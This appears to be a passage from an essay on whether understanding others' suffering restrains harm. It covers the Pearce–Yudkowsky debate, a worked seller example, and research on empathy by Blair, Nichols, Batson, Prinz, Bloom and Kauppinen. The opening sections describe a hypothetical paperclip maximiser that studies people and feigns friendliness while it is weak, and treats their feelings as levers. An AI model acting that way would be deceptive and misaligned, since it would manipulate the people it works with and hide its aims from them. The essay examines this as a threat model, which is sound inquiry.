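A machine might not need to predict people the way humans predict each other. As Yudkowsky puts it, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." The machine could run a separate model of a person, perhaps using quite different methods from its own thinking, and keep the results apart from its own state.

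His standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. While it was still too weak to do without people, it would study what made them friendly and do it. It might smile whenever it made a paperclip, if smiling helped. It would treat people the way an operator treats a workshop machine, learning that some levers produce coins, that others might fire a bullet, and that the order of pulling them matters.

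Yudkowsky thinks humans feel sympathy by default, but observes that we can switch it off. A bystander to a war may wince at a photograph of a dead child from either side, while the two sides go on killing each other. The people fighting have human brains too, and can presumably predict each other's fear well enough to use it.

### The exchange between Pearce and Yudkowsky

In 2013 Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments under that year's *Decision Theory FAQ*, which a contributor called crazy88 had co-written for LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The dispute began with the FAQ's example of a rational agent, a woman called Jane who chooses to eat a hamburger. Pearce objected that she had ignored a much stronger preference than her own, the cow's preference not to have its throat slit. Jane gives her own wish extra weight because she feels it directly. Pearce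 regarded this as an error of perspective, comparable to putting the Earth at the centre of the universe.

Yudkowsky replied that he too thought happiness was more important than paperclips, and that he considered this judgement true. But he denied that its truth would motivate every possible mind. A paperclip maximiser could know that it was making people miserable and carry on. The knowledge would stop it only if knowing a fact could determine what a mind does regardless of the mind's design.

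Pearce tried to imagine how anyone could value paperclips above everything. Electrodes in the brain's reward centres and enough indoctrination might produce a human fanatic. But an intelligent fanatic would eventually study neuroscience and discover that paperclips seemed wonderful to him only because of signals from his pleasure centres, and that they would stop seeming wonderful if a drug blocked those signals. Agony doesn't depend on anything outside itself in this way, so learning how the brain works would not make it seem any less bad.

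Yudkowsky had a different agent in mind, a maximiser that feels neither pleasure nor pain. It has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, even when that action changes its own design. It has no fondness for paperclips that learning neuroscience could remove. To show that such an agent was impossible, Pearce would have to show that nothing could accurately calculate how many paperclips an action would produce, because a designer could build a machine that acts on the results of any such calculation.

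Pearce accepted that an unconscious agent might behave like this, but he asked what would happen if it discovered consciousness. He thought the existence of agony was a momentous fact about nature, and he couldn't see how the agent would keep its goal after learning it. In his view, anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it.

Yudkowsky answered that the maximiser could know everything about happiness that was relevant to its plans. It could know how a human brain represents happiness, how badly the person wants it, and why philosophers write papers about how hard it is to describe. It would never be happy itself, but nothing a happy person did would surprise it. He argued that if this counts as a lack of knowledge, then Pearce could never know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, because knowing it would make him feel compelled to make paperclips.

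Another participant similarly objected that Pearce's argument proved too much. If understanding the experience of torture forces any agent to prevent torture, then fully understanding someone's rapture over paperclips should force us to make paperclips.

Pearce doubted there was any such experience to understand. He said that bliss has no special connection with paperclips, and he couldn't see how anything could matter without pleasure or pain. If a separate kind of value did exist, he thought, humans were ignorant of it and should find a way to add it to their minds, as they might one day add a bat's echolocation. He couldn't say how a mind that felt both kinds of value would choose between them, and admitted he was "floundering".

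These replies work better against the paperclip enthusiast than against the maximiser. On Pearce's account, we would share the enthusiast's delight, which would give us a reason to want more delight but not necessarily more paperclips. The maximiser has no delight for us to share, and nothing in its design responds to our pain. Pearce can insist that the maximiser doesn't fully understand us, but Yudkowsky can accept that use of "understand" without changing his forecast of what the maximiser will do.

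Yudkowsky also tried to explain why happiness seems as if it must attract every mind. He suggested that the attraction is how a brain represents its own instruction to pursue something, so when we imagine another mind understanding happiness, we imagine it having that instruction too. Pearce objected that heroin reportedly gives bliss without desire. That is a fair point against treating happiness as mere motivation. But if a mind can feel bliss without being moved to act, Pearce needs a separate reason to think that a mind couldn't feel pain without being moved to act.

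In a larger concession, he agreed that psychopaths can often predict other people better than those people can predict themselves, though he still denied that psychopaths fully understand them. This gives Yudkowsky most of what he needs for his argument about humans. It doesn't settle the question for machines, because a psychopath has felt pain and a machine may never have felt anything.

One participant suggested that a maximiser might model a person in such detail that the model itself suffered. Another replied that this pain would change nothing unless it influenced the part that chose actions, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock doesn't change its course when thrown. Even if the pain did have that influence, it would be only one consideration among others, and according to a further comment, the agent might accept it in exchange for paperclips.

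### A seller who learns to read his customers

Some invented numbers show how this works. A man sells burglar alarms. He can make an honest offer, which earns him 30 and harms nobody, or he can frighten the customer with stories of break-ins. Frightening a customer does 60 worth of harm whether or not it leads to a sale, and earns him 100 if it works. If p is the chance that it works, then

score for frightening = p × G − w × 60

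where G is now the prize for a successful sale. At first he reads people poorly and p is 0.4. With practice he learns who lives alone and which story will keep them awake, and p rises to 0.8.

| Chance of success | Prize | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 1 | Score for an honest offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | −20 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 100 | 30 |

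If w is 0, the seller frightens his customers from the start, and learning to read them doubles what he expects to earn by doing so. If w is 1, he counts their harm as heavily as his own gain, and when the prize is 100 he stays honest both before and after he learns to read them. He would do better by frightening them only if it worked more than nine times in ten.

At a prize of 200, the seller with a w of 1 is honest only while he is bad at reading people. When p is 0.8, frightening customers scores 100, against 30 for the honest offer. He cares about his customers as much as before, but his expected gain from frightening them now outweighs that concern. He would stay honest only if w were above about 2.2, which means counting a customer's harm at more than twice his own gain.

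Reading people would also help the seller find customers who wanted an alarm, a benefit the example leaves out by assuming that it helps only with frightening them. If this doubled his honest earnings to 60, the seller with a w of 1 would have a stronger reason to stay honest at a prize of 100, but frightening people would still be his better option at 200.

He might also find that he had underestimated the harm, like the trickster who thought the widow would only be annoyed at losing her money. If he raised his estimate of H from 60 to 140, then with a prize of 200 and a w of 1, frightening people would score only 20, and he would go back to making honest offers.

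## The view that shared feeling, not understanding, holds people back

The burglar-alarm seller's honesty depended on w, the weight he gave his customers' suffering, but the example assigned him a weight without explaining where it came from. On a third view, people get that weight from a feeling. Someone who sees that a customer is frightened will usually feel uneasy too, and the unease makes it unpleasant to frighten customers. Because noticing fear and sharing it usually happen together, it is easy to credit the noticing with the restraint that the shared feeling produces.

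David Hume and Adam Smith held early versions of this view. Hume compared people to violin strings, which vibrate when one of them is plucked, and he thought this sympathy gave moral distinctions their power to move us. Smith, as Denham explains, also traced the force of moral claims to our natural tendency to mirror each other's behaviour and feelings. Neither had experiments showing how sharing another person's fear could stop someone from causing it.

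### From a victim's tears to restraint

A dog that is winning a fight will often stop if its opponent rolls over and exposes its throat. In 1995 Blair proposed that humans have something similar, a "violence inhibition mechanism" that responds to signs of distress such as sobbing or a sad face. If a boy hits his sister to get a toy and she cries, her crying makes him feel bad and he stops. After this has happened a few times, just thinking of hitting her makes him feel bad, so he can hold back before anyone cries.

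In his 2005 paper, Blair describes this as learning from rewards and punishments. Frightened and sad faces act as punishments, so people become less likely to repeat whatever seems to have caused the expression, and a sad face also prompts them to make amends. Happy faces act as rewards. An angry face prompts someone to stop what they are doing now, without teaching them whether to do it another time. Blair thinks the responses to fear, sadness and happiness depend on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that also helps animals learn to avoid painful things.

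None of this requires the boy to think about his sister's mind. Her crying could bother him the way a smoke alarm does. According to Blair, even a purely verbal report can upset people through learned associations. People who hear that Adam has just lost his house don't have to imagine losing their own to be upset, because the idea of losing a house already has unpleasant associations for them.

Parents often tell a child who has upset another child to look at how upset that child is. If Blair is right, this should work only on children who are bothered by the other child's distress. He cites a study in which this and other positive kinds of parenting were associated with less antisocial behaviour in healthy children, but made no significant difference in children with psychopathic tendencies.

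The psychologist Martin Hoffman gives understanding a larger role. In his account, children first feel distress without knowing whose it is, as when newborns cry because they hear other newborns crying. As a child learns that other people have feelings, some of this distress turns into concern for them. Once the child can also see that he caused someone's pain, he feels guilty. Parents help him see this by pointing out the victim's suffering, and eventually he feels guilty at the thought of hurting someone. So the motivation comes from shared distress, which understanding directs towards the victim and the child's own part in what happened.

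Hoffman observed a 13-month-old who looked distressed when he saw a sad adult and then offered the adult his favourite doll. Hoffman thought that children of this age confuse other people's inner states with their own. Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, points out that the boy gave the doll to the adult rather than hugging it himself. He seems to have known who was sad, and his mistake was to assume that everyone finds the same things comforting.

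Nichols concludes that caring about someone requires very little understanding of them. He proposes a "Concern Mechanism". When a person has a simple thought that somebody is in distress, for example that John is getting a painful shock, the mechanism produces a feeling that motivates the person to help John. The person doesn't need to imagine being John, or to realise that John might have beliefs and tastes unlike their own.

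Nichols argues that the simple thought is necessary because catching someone's distress can't explain why people stay to help. If another person's cries were merely unpleasant, like bad music, people could leave the room. In a study he cites, people on their way out of an experiment passed a man who cried out and collapsed, apparently from an electric shock. All of them offered help when he was no longer touching the equipment, and over 90% did when he was still touching it and might have been dangerous to approach. They could easily have walked on, but they would still have known that a man was lying on the floor. If this knowledge produces the feeling, walking away won't remove it.

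Nichols's main evidence that the thought can be so simple comes from toddlers. In one study, mothers recorded how their children reacted when someone was upset. The children showed concern in fewer than a tenth of cases at 13 to 15 months, and in about a quarter by 23 to 25 months. Yet children usually can't work out that someone else has a false belief until about age four. Nichols also describes an experiment in which parents pretended to hit their own finger with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but they comforted the parent just as often. The finding about comfort is weak because few children in any group offered it.

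He leaves open whether the feeling is a distinct emotion of concern, unlike what the victim feels, or sadness at the victim's sadness. In one experiment, preschoolers could either play with attractive toys or pack crayons for children in hospital. Those whose heart rates slowed, which researchers treat as a sign of sympathy, packed more, but what the children said about their feelings didn't predict how much they helped. In another study, of adults, looking sad predicted helping better than looking sympathetic did. If the feeling is a distinct emotion, "shared feeling" is the wrong name for what restrains people, although it would still be a feeling and not just knowledge.

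Denham gives three reasons for doubting that concern has a mechanism of its own. First, evolution rarely produces redundant systems, and a separate system for concern would be redundant because a person who shares someone's distress, and knows whose distress it is, already has a motive to relieve it. Second, children echo other people's feelings before they understand whose feelings they are, and only later show concern. The brain regions involved in sharing feelings also seem to have evolved before those involved in concern. Third, concern appears as children learn to distinguish themselves from others and discover that they can change how others feel, which suggests to her that these new skills reshape a response the child already had.

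These arguments make her account plausible, but they don't rule out Nichols's. An earlier stage of development isn't always necessary for a later one. Most babies crawl before they walk, for example, but some learn to walk without ever crawling. The argument from redundancy also depends on shared distress reliably leading people to help. If it often leads them to look away, a separate mechanism for concern would be useful.

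### Batson's experiments

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Batson tried to find out whether people who feel for someone want to help them or only want to feel better themselves. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. By "ultimate goal" they mean a final goal. Taking pleasure in achieving it doesn't make it selfish, provided the pleasure wasn't the aim.

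An office story illustrates the method of Batson's experiments. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly charming to Frank, who is plain but rich. He wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Now that Suzie has another way to get to the concert, Frank can tell what she was after. The experiments similarly gave people a way to feel better without helping, then recorded whether they still helped.

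*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) describes an experiment in which 44 women students watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks while she worked. Elaine was an actor on videotape. The researchers told some women that they would have to watch only the first two rounds, which made escape easy, and told the rest that they would have to watch them all. After two rounds, with Elaine obviously suffering, each woman could offer to take her place.

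The researchers also varied how much the women felt for Elaine. Beforehand, each woman saw a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either similar to her own or very different. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) reports that when escape was easy, 18% of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them offered to swap, compared with 91% of those who thought she was similar. If the groups were of equal size, that is 2 out of 11 women compared with 10 out of 11. It also reports that when escape was difficult, about 60% of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them offered to swap.

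Batson thinks the women who felt little for Elaine mainly wanted to stop being uncomfortable. They could do that by leaving, so they helped much more often when they couldn't leave. The others wanted Elaine's pain to stop, and leaving would not have stopped it.

In a 1982 experiment, Toi and Batson played students a recording about Carol, a student with broken legs. To raise empathy, they told some students to imagine how she felt, and told others to attend carefully to the information. Those who imagined her feelings were more likely to help when they could easily avoid seeing her afterward.

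Critics can explain these results without altruism. Walking away ends the discomfort of watching, but someone who has just imagined Carol's feelings may still help to avoid feeling guilty later or to be thanked. Batson therefore ran further studies, which Denham recounts, to remove these rewards and punishments. Empathy still led to more help when he made helping anonymous, gave people good excuses for refusing, told them they would never hear how their help had turned out, or promised those who refused an experience as pleasant as helping.

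Another suggestion was that people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's happiness when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three tests of this idea. In one, some participants knew they would hear about the improvement of the woman they helped, and others knew they would not. In the other two, participants learned that the chance of good news about a person in need was 20%, 50% or 80%, then chose whether to get an update. Their choices did not follow the pattern that a wish for shared joy would produce.

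Some critics argued instead that empathy makes people see something of themselves in the other person, so that helping her is partly a way of helping oneself. This objection is harder to test because it concerns whether "self" and "other" are separate enough for the word "altruism" to apply. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson judged that 35 years of experiments had given his hypothesis quite strong support. His judgment seems fair for the claim that feeling for someone can produce a wish to help them that leaving does not satisfy.

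The experiments support the view about shared feeling less directly, because Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling *for* another person, not feeling *as* they do. In-Mind's *Altruism* makes this distinction explicit. Someone could feel tenderness for Elaine without feeling anything like an electric shock.

The instruction to imagine Carol's feelings is also a problem because, as Nichols notes, it would give people a more detailed idea of her distress as well as more feeling for her, so the extra help might come from either. The experiment with Elaine separates the two better. Both groups of women saw the same tape and presumably understood her pain about equally well, but when they were free to leave, most of one group did so without helping her. Nichols suspects that the similar questionnaires simply made the women like Elaine more. He also notes that nearly a third of the people in the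 low-empathy groups across Batson's studies helped anyway.

The students had not caused Elaine's shocks, so the study measured willingness to rescue someone rather than reluctance to harm them. A closer test of restraint used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Batson and a colleague told participants that their partner had already betrayed them. Only 5% of an ordinary group cooperated, compared with 45% of a group whom the researchers had led to empathise with the partner. Those who cooperated gave up an advantage they could have taken at their partner's expense, though more than half of the empathising group still took it.

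### When shared feeling drives people away

Hoffman recognised that shared distress can turn people away from a victim, since looking at something else usually ends the distress, as helping does. He thought people were most likely to turn away when the feeling became too strong, because someone who is overwhelmed starts to focus on their own state. Denham adds that this kind of distress is associated with less moral motivation.

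Personal distress gives an agent a reason to avoid seeing suffering, which isn't the same as a reason to avoid causing it. A trickster who can't bear to see the widow cry might well leave her alone if he had to collect the money in person. But if he can empty her account from another town, he can take the money without seeing her cry. Blair's mechanism could restrain him then only if he had learned to be troubled by the thought of theft itself. On Nichols's account, he would be troubled as long as he believed she was suffering, though he could still try not to think about it.

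### Rats and the shock lever

Experimenters can make people feel more or less for a stranger, but they can't ethically disable the capacity for shared feeling to see how that affects restraint. They have come closer with rats. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. They found out which lever each rat preferred, then wired that lever to shock a second rat behind a perforated, transparent divider. The other lever gave the same food, so the rats gave up little by sparing their neighbour. Each rat pressing the levers had received four shocks itself before the test.

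Of 24 rats, 9 significantly reduced their use of the shock lever, by between 25% and 80%. The other 15 did not, but they changed levers as readily as the 9 when the researchers offered three pellets for doing so, so they weren't simply stuck in their habits. The rats that switched to avoid shocking the victims were the ones that hesitated before collecting their food after a shock and spent less time over it. The victims' squeaks and freezing didn't predict which rats would switch.

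In another group, the victims received the same shocks at times unrelated to the lever presses. None of the eight rats pressing the lever switched. This fits Blair's account well, since a rat can learn to avoid an action only if distress follows it.

Experience of pain seemed to matter too. Only 2 of 14 rats that had never been shocked themselves switched levers, no more than expected by chance, although Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. The size of the reward also mattered. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, 3 of 7 rats switched, but when the harmful lever gave three, none of 11 did. In the simple model, G − wH, these rats have a w above zero, but a third pellet was enough to outweigh wH.

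The researchers then tested the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had found cells there that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat receive shocks. Silencing the region made rats freeze less when they saw another rat shocked, but did not reduce their freezing when they heard a sound they had learned to fear.

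Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues injected 11 rats with a drug that quietens this region and another 12 with salt water. The rats given salt water moved away from the shock lever, while the drugged rats kept using it. This is the most direct evidence that reluctance to harm depends on a brain region involved in feeling pain oneself. But the experiment compared different rats, and the drugged ones received the drug before the first shock. It therefore shows that the drug prevented a reluctance from forming, not that it removed an existing one.

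Other explanations are possible. The drug might have made rats worse at changing any habit, and only 13 rats took the test for this, too few to rule out a small effect. The drugged rats also froze about as much as the others after a shock, which counts somewhat against the idea that the drug worked by dulling shared fear.

Even the rats that switched levers may not have cared about their neighbours. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues suggest that a victim's reactions could remind a rat of its own shocks and make it afraid for itself. Rats also switch levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. *Why help others?* describes a rat version of Batson's escape test, in which rats could free a trapped cagemate and some could also retreat to a dark room. Those with the dark room took longer to free the cagemate, as one would expect if they helped partly to escape the distress.

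Other laboratories have found similar behaviour using different experiments. The rats in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* pressed a lever less often when a sound warned that pressing would shock another rat, and even less often when it warned that they would be shocked themselves. In a harsher test by Hess and colleagues, described in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, one lever gave food and shocked the neighbour, while the other did neither. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no clear difference between the sexes.

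The rat behind the divider benefits equally whether its neighbour stops pressing out of kindness or merely because it is upset. The motive starts to matter when the one doing the harm can relieve its own distress by retreating to a dark room instead of stopping the harm.

### Acting well and learning to act well

The claim that people need empathy to be moral can mean two things, and Denham argues that one of them is false. She considers only moral judgements about other people's welfare, because following other moral rules, such as keeping kosher, doesn't require empathy. On the first reading, whenever someone acts on such a judgement, empathy is motivating them at that moment. On the second, a person must have felt empathy while growing up to become someone these judgements can motivate.

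Denham's exhausted nurse, who still wants her patients to recover, is a counterexample to the first claim. Denham also describes a man who goes on serving the homeless after he has stopped feeling anything for them, even when they irritate or disgust him. He still wants to relieve their hardship for its own sake. Batson's results are consistent with this, because they show that empathy can produce such a wish, not that only empathy can.

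The second claim is compatible with the nurse and the volunteer. On the usual account, a child who shares other people's feelings finds it unpleasant when someone hurts another person and pleasant when someone comforts them. Over the years these reactions become settled dispositions to disapprove of hurting people and approve of helping them. By late adolescence the dispositions can work without the feelings that formed them. Blair and Hoffman give more detailed versions of this account.

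If this view is true, people who never shared others' distress should grow up without much moral motivation, and psychopathy seems to be an example. Autism seems to be the opposite case, since many autistic people respond to others' distress and generally follow rules against harming them. Denham does not think these cases settle the matter. The philosopher Heidi Maibom has suggested that psychopaths' weak sense of fear could explain both their lack of empathy and their lack of moral motivation, in which case the lack of empathy would not be the cause.

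Denham also cites the neuroscientist Jean Decety's finding that psychopaths' brains differ from other people's in regions associated with concern, but not in those associated with sharing feelings. If that is right, someone can share distress without developing concern, and concern must have some other source. This would count against the second claim and support Nichols, whose mechanism Denham rejects.

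She sees more promise in research on attachment, the bond between infants and their caregivers. Infants whose moods changed in step with their mothers' during the first year showed more empathy at ages 6 and 16. In another study, infants who had a close, responsive relationship with their caregiver showed greater awareness of guilt at 45 months. Such studies can't show that sharing feelings early in life produced the later conscience, because a warm mother may also pass on a warm temperament or be better at explaining why hitting is wrong.

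## The view that restraint comes from rules, reasons and other emotions

In *Against Empathy* (2011), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people don't need empathy to judge what is right, to learn it or to do it, and that emotions such as anger and guilt matter more. He thinks that being punished can teach a child that hitting is wrong without any help from empathy. When a boy hits another child at nursery, an adult will probably shout at him, send him out of the room and tell his parents. He may forget the other child altogether, but he will be miserable and will connect the misery with hitting.

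He uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy, which is feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have. He believes that moral judgments consist of emotions, and he does not object to emotion as such.

### Prinz on judging, learning and acting

Prinz begins with what people feel when they condemn something. If a man robs a woman in the street, an onlooker who empathises with her may feel frightened and helpless, but he feels angry at the robber. He need not have caught that anger from her, because he would also be angry at a pickpocket whose victim hadn't yet noticed that her purse was gone. People also condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it, and they resent thefts from themselves, when there is nobody else to empathise with. Prinz concludes that we learn to attach anger directly to kinds of action, so that once someone has classed an act as stealing, they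 already disapprove of it.

Children could learn these attachments from punishment, which makes them frightened, sad or ashamed, and from copying the outrage of adults. A child who felt little fear or sadness of any kind would learn less from both, so Prinz, like Maibom, doubts that a lack of empathy explains psychopaths' moral failings.

Adults also punish children for breaking conventions, such as rules about what to wear to school. If children learned morality only from punishment, it isn't clear why they would come to think that hitting is wrong even when a teacher allows it. Prinz points out in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2013) that children distinguish moral rules from conventions before they are three, whereas empathy doesn't play much part in their moral reasoning until high school. But toddlers might be upset by other children's crying for years before they give it as a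 reason why hitting is wrong. *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that empathy may still be necessary for developing at least some forms of morality.

Guilt is unpleasant, so people avoid doing what they expect to feel guilty about. It also moves them to make amends. In an experiment that Prinz cites, people who had given electric shocks to an innocent person later made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who had not. People can give up just as much when they act on anger, and players in economic games will pay to punish someone who doesn't cooperate.

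Prinz considers empathy weak by comparison. He relies on *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, a 1997 critique of Batson's work by Steven Neuberg and colleagues, which concludes that empathy alone produces only superficial help. Batson's volunteers offered to take a stranger's electric shocks, which seems more than superficial. Prinz replies that guilt and reward together might still explain the help, because Batson ruled them out only one at a time.

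Denham objects that Prinz gets this result partly by leaving concern out of his definition of empathy. In one study Prinz cites, children who watched someone in need with a worried frown were more likely to help, while children who mirrored the person's sadness were not. Prinz counts only the mirroring as empathy. If concern grows out of shared feeling, as Denham believes, then Prinz has almost assumed his conclusion.

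Prinz thinks well of concern and leaves open the possibility that morality requires it. He describes a drug addict who is euphoric after another hit. Someone who empathised with her would feel joy, but someone concerned for her would worry. So a defender of Prinz's position can accept that the nurse cares about the widow, as long as caring doesn't require the nurse to feel lonely herself.

### Bloom and the sick child

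The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a related case in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark (Kidder, 2021, *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*). After a gunman killed children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, people sent so many toys and so much money to Newtown, Connecticut, a fairly affluent town, that officials asked them to stop. More schoolchildren died in shootings in Chicago that year, and their families received nothing comparable.

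Experiments have found the same pattern. People gave more towards developing a life-saving drug when they saw a picture of one child who needed it than when they heard that eight children needed it. Empathy also tends to be stronger for people like ourselves. In a brain-imaging study, Chinese and white participants watched a needle go into someone's face, and a region involved in feeling pain responded more strongly when that person was from their own racial group.

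Bloom's alternative is "rational compassion", which means acting out of concern for people's welfare but working out how to help by reasoning about costs and benefits, not by feeling what they feel (affective empathy). This is attractive as advice to a charity, but less so as advice on raising children if Hoffman is right that concern develops out of shared distress. Discouraging children from sharing others' distress might then keep them from developing the compassion that Bloom's approach needs.

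Batson, whose earlier experiments had linked empathy to altruism, also supplied some of the best evidence that empathy can lead people to act unfairly. In 1995 he and three colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a waiting list, and let them move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the help more. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Of those asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

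The simple model can represent this by giving each person affected a separate weight. Suppose that moving Sheri up the list spares her 4 units of suffering but adds 6 units to the other children's. An agent that weighs everyone's suffering at 1 will leave the list alone. If imagining Sheri's feelings raises her weight to 3, the benefit to her counts as 12, which outweighs the 6 units of added suffering, and the agent moves her. The other children are then worse off because the agent cares more about Sheri, even though it cares about them as much as before.

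In another experiment in the same paper, participants assigned tasks to two workers, and those who felt for one of them tended to favour that worker. Afterwards, they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. So they had knowingly broken a rule they accepted to help someone they felt sorry for.

The results are a bigger problem for Prinz and Bloom than either suggests. What Batson calls empathy is really concern, which Prinz recommends partly because he thinks it depends less on who is similar or nearby. Yet concern for Sheri appears to have been partial enough to move her ahead of other children on the list. Bloom can answer that compassion needs reasoning to direct it, but then it is the reasoning that protects the other children.

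### Hurting one person for the sake of another

Moving Sheri up the list harmed other children only as a side effect. Buffone and Poulin (2014), in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*, tested whether empathy could lead people to hurt someone directly. They gave 162 students a story about another student who was badly short of money. According to The Independent's *Empathy is linked to violence and aggression, say US psychologists*, the student was frightened by this in one version and not really bothered in the other. The participants then learned that this student would compete against a second student in a maths test for $20, and chose how much painful hot sauce the rival would have to eat beforehand.

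Pacific Standard's *The Dark Side of Empathy* reports that when the experiment had encouraged empathy, participants assigned more hot sauce to the rival, who had done nothing wrong, but only if the needy student was distressed. The paper itself links the increase to variants of genes connected with the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. This is a reason for caution, since findings that depend on particular gene variants in samples of this size have often failed to replicate.

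Bloom presented the study as evidence that caring for one person can cause "baseless aggression" towards another. *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* (Farsides, 2015) reviewed the study in detail and found no compelling evidence of this. It may also be wrong to call the behaviour baseless, because giving the rival hot sauce was a way of helping the needy student win, though it would still have hurt the rival.

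People more often turn on someone they blame. Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, showed 110 people short animated scenes in which one person hurt another. When the harm was deliberate, participants rated how sorry they felt for the victim at an average of 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for the perpetrator. Those who felt sorrier for the victim wanted harsher punishment, largely because they thought the perpetrator was meaner. These are correlations between opinions about animated scenes, and participants did not actually punish anyone. Punishing an attacker can also protect future victims. A second study found that people with more callous and unemotional traits felt less concern for the victims but still leaned towards harsh punishment.

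### Kennett's argument from autism

If shared feeling is an erratic guide, something else must keep most people decent most of the time. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that it is respect for reasons. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, and some describe working it out deliberately from rules and past experience. Yet they are often notably conscientious and take trouble to find out how to treat people properly. Kennett took this as support for Immanuel Kant's view that a person can act rightly because they recognise a reason to, without first feeling sympathy. On her account, psychopaths read people well enough but don't take reasons seriously, including reasons that concern their own future.

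The usual reply is that Kennett's examples show difficulty with cognitive empathy, while affective empathy is often intact. Denham reports that many autistic people match non-autistic people on measures such as copying facial expressions and bodily arousal at someone's distress. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, suggests that autistic people may have to infer what someone feels but can then share it. If so, shared feeling could still be what motivates them.

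The evidence is mixed. Prinz cites a 2007 study in which autistic participants scored lower than others on several empathy scales but high on personal distress, and he suggests that some may be upset by a disturbing picture without attributing suffering to the person in it. Later work makes this less convincing as a general account. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received painful stimulation. Weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and not with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it. A large questionnaire study by Ido Shalev and colleagues in 2022 linked autism to more emotional empathy relative to cognitive empathy, although people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy are a poor guide to their ability.

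Difficulty reading other people is not a moral failing. The sociologist Damian Milton has pointed out that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too.

So autism doesn't give Kennett's argument the clear example it needs of people who feel little for others and behave well purely because they respect reasons. A weaker version of her argument still holds. Someone can be upset by another person's distress without knowing what would help, or what they owe to people whose distress they haven't noticed, and many autistic people evidently care about getting these things right. Kauppinen, who defends empathy, also accepts that someone could want to be morally good, and act on that wish, without feeling empathy.

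### Kauppinen's impartial standpoint

Kauppinen agrees with Prinz and Bloom that people's first empathic reactions are biased, but he thinks the remedy is to correct them. Suppose a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin and the man brushes past him. I will resent the rich man if I empathise with the beggar, but not if I empathise with the rich man, who says he has worked hard for his money. I can't comfortably hold both attitudes, and if everybody sided with their friends, people would quarrel endlessly.

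Hume and Smith proposed a way to correct bias in how people feel for others, which Kauppinen develops. People can ask how the situation would look to a sympathetic observer with no personal stake in it. This means reducing their feeling for those close to them and increasing it for strangers. With practice, this can become a habit that takes little effort.

Kauppinen illustrates the difference with two soldiers who each kill a harmless Afghan family to relieve their frustration, one with a gun at close range and the other with a drone controlled from Miami. Most people recoil more from the first killing. But someone who imagines being one of the family members about to die will object equally to both.

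He also answers Prinz's cases of tax evasion and mass killing, where there are no victims in view or too many to imagine. He argues that people first form principles by empathising, more or less impartially, in small and simple cases, then apply those principles where they can't empathise. On the same grounds, he objects to Prinz that parents can pass on a rule against stealing by punishing their children, but somebody must have objected to stealing before the rule existed.

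Kauppinen cites experiments by Eran Halperin and colleagues as evidence that people can correct their feelings. The researchers showed Israeli participants slides likely to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond "like scientists", in a cold and detached way. Those participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies. A follow-up, based on the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, found a similar effect that was still present five months later.

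Kauppinen admits that thinking like a scientist isn't the same as being an impartial and sympathetic observer. The instruction to think like a scientist asked people to feel less, which is closer to what Bloom recommends. A 2018 study that Kidder cites fits Kauppinen's view better. In it, distance made people less willing to help a victim they knew nothing about, but not one whom the researchers had identified. More information about a particular person seems to have overcome a bias against distant victims.

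People can probably correct much of the bias that empathy is accused of, but only if they are willing to. Kauppinen attributes that willingness largely to the need to get along with others. Someone powerful enough not to care what others thought of him would feel that need less, and might go on empathising only with his friends.

### Restraint without empathy, and empathy without restraint

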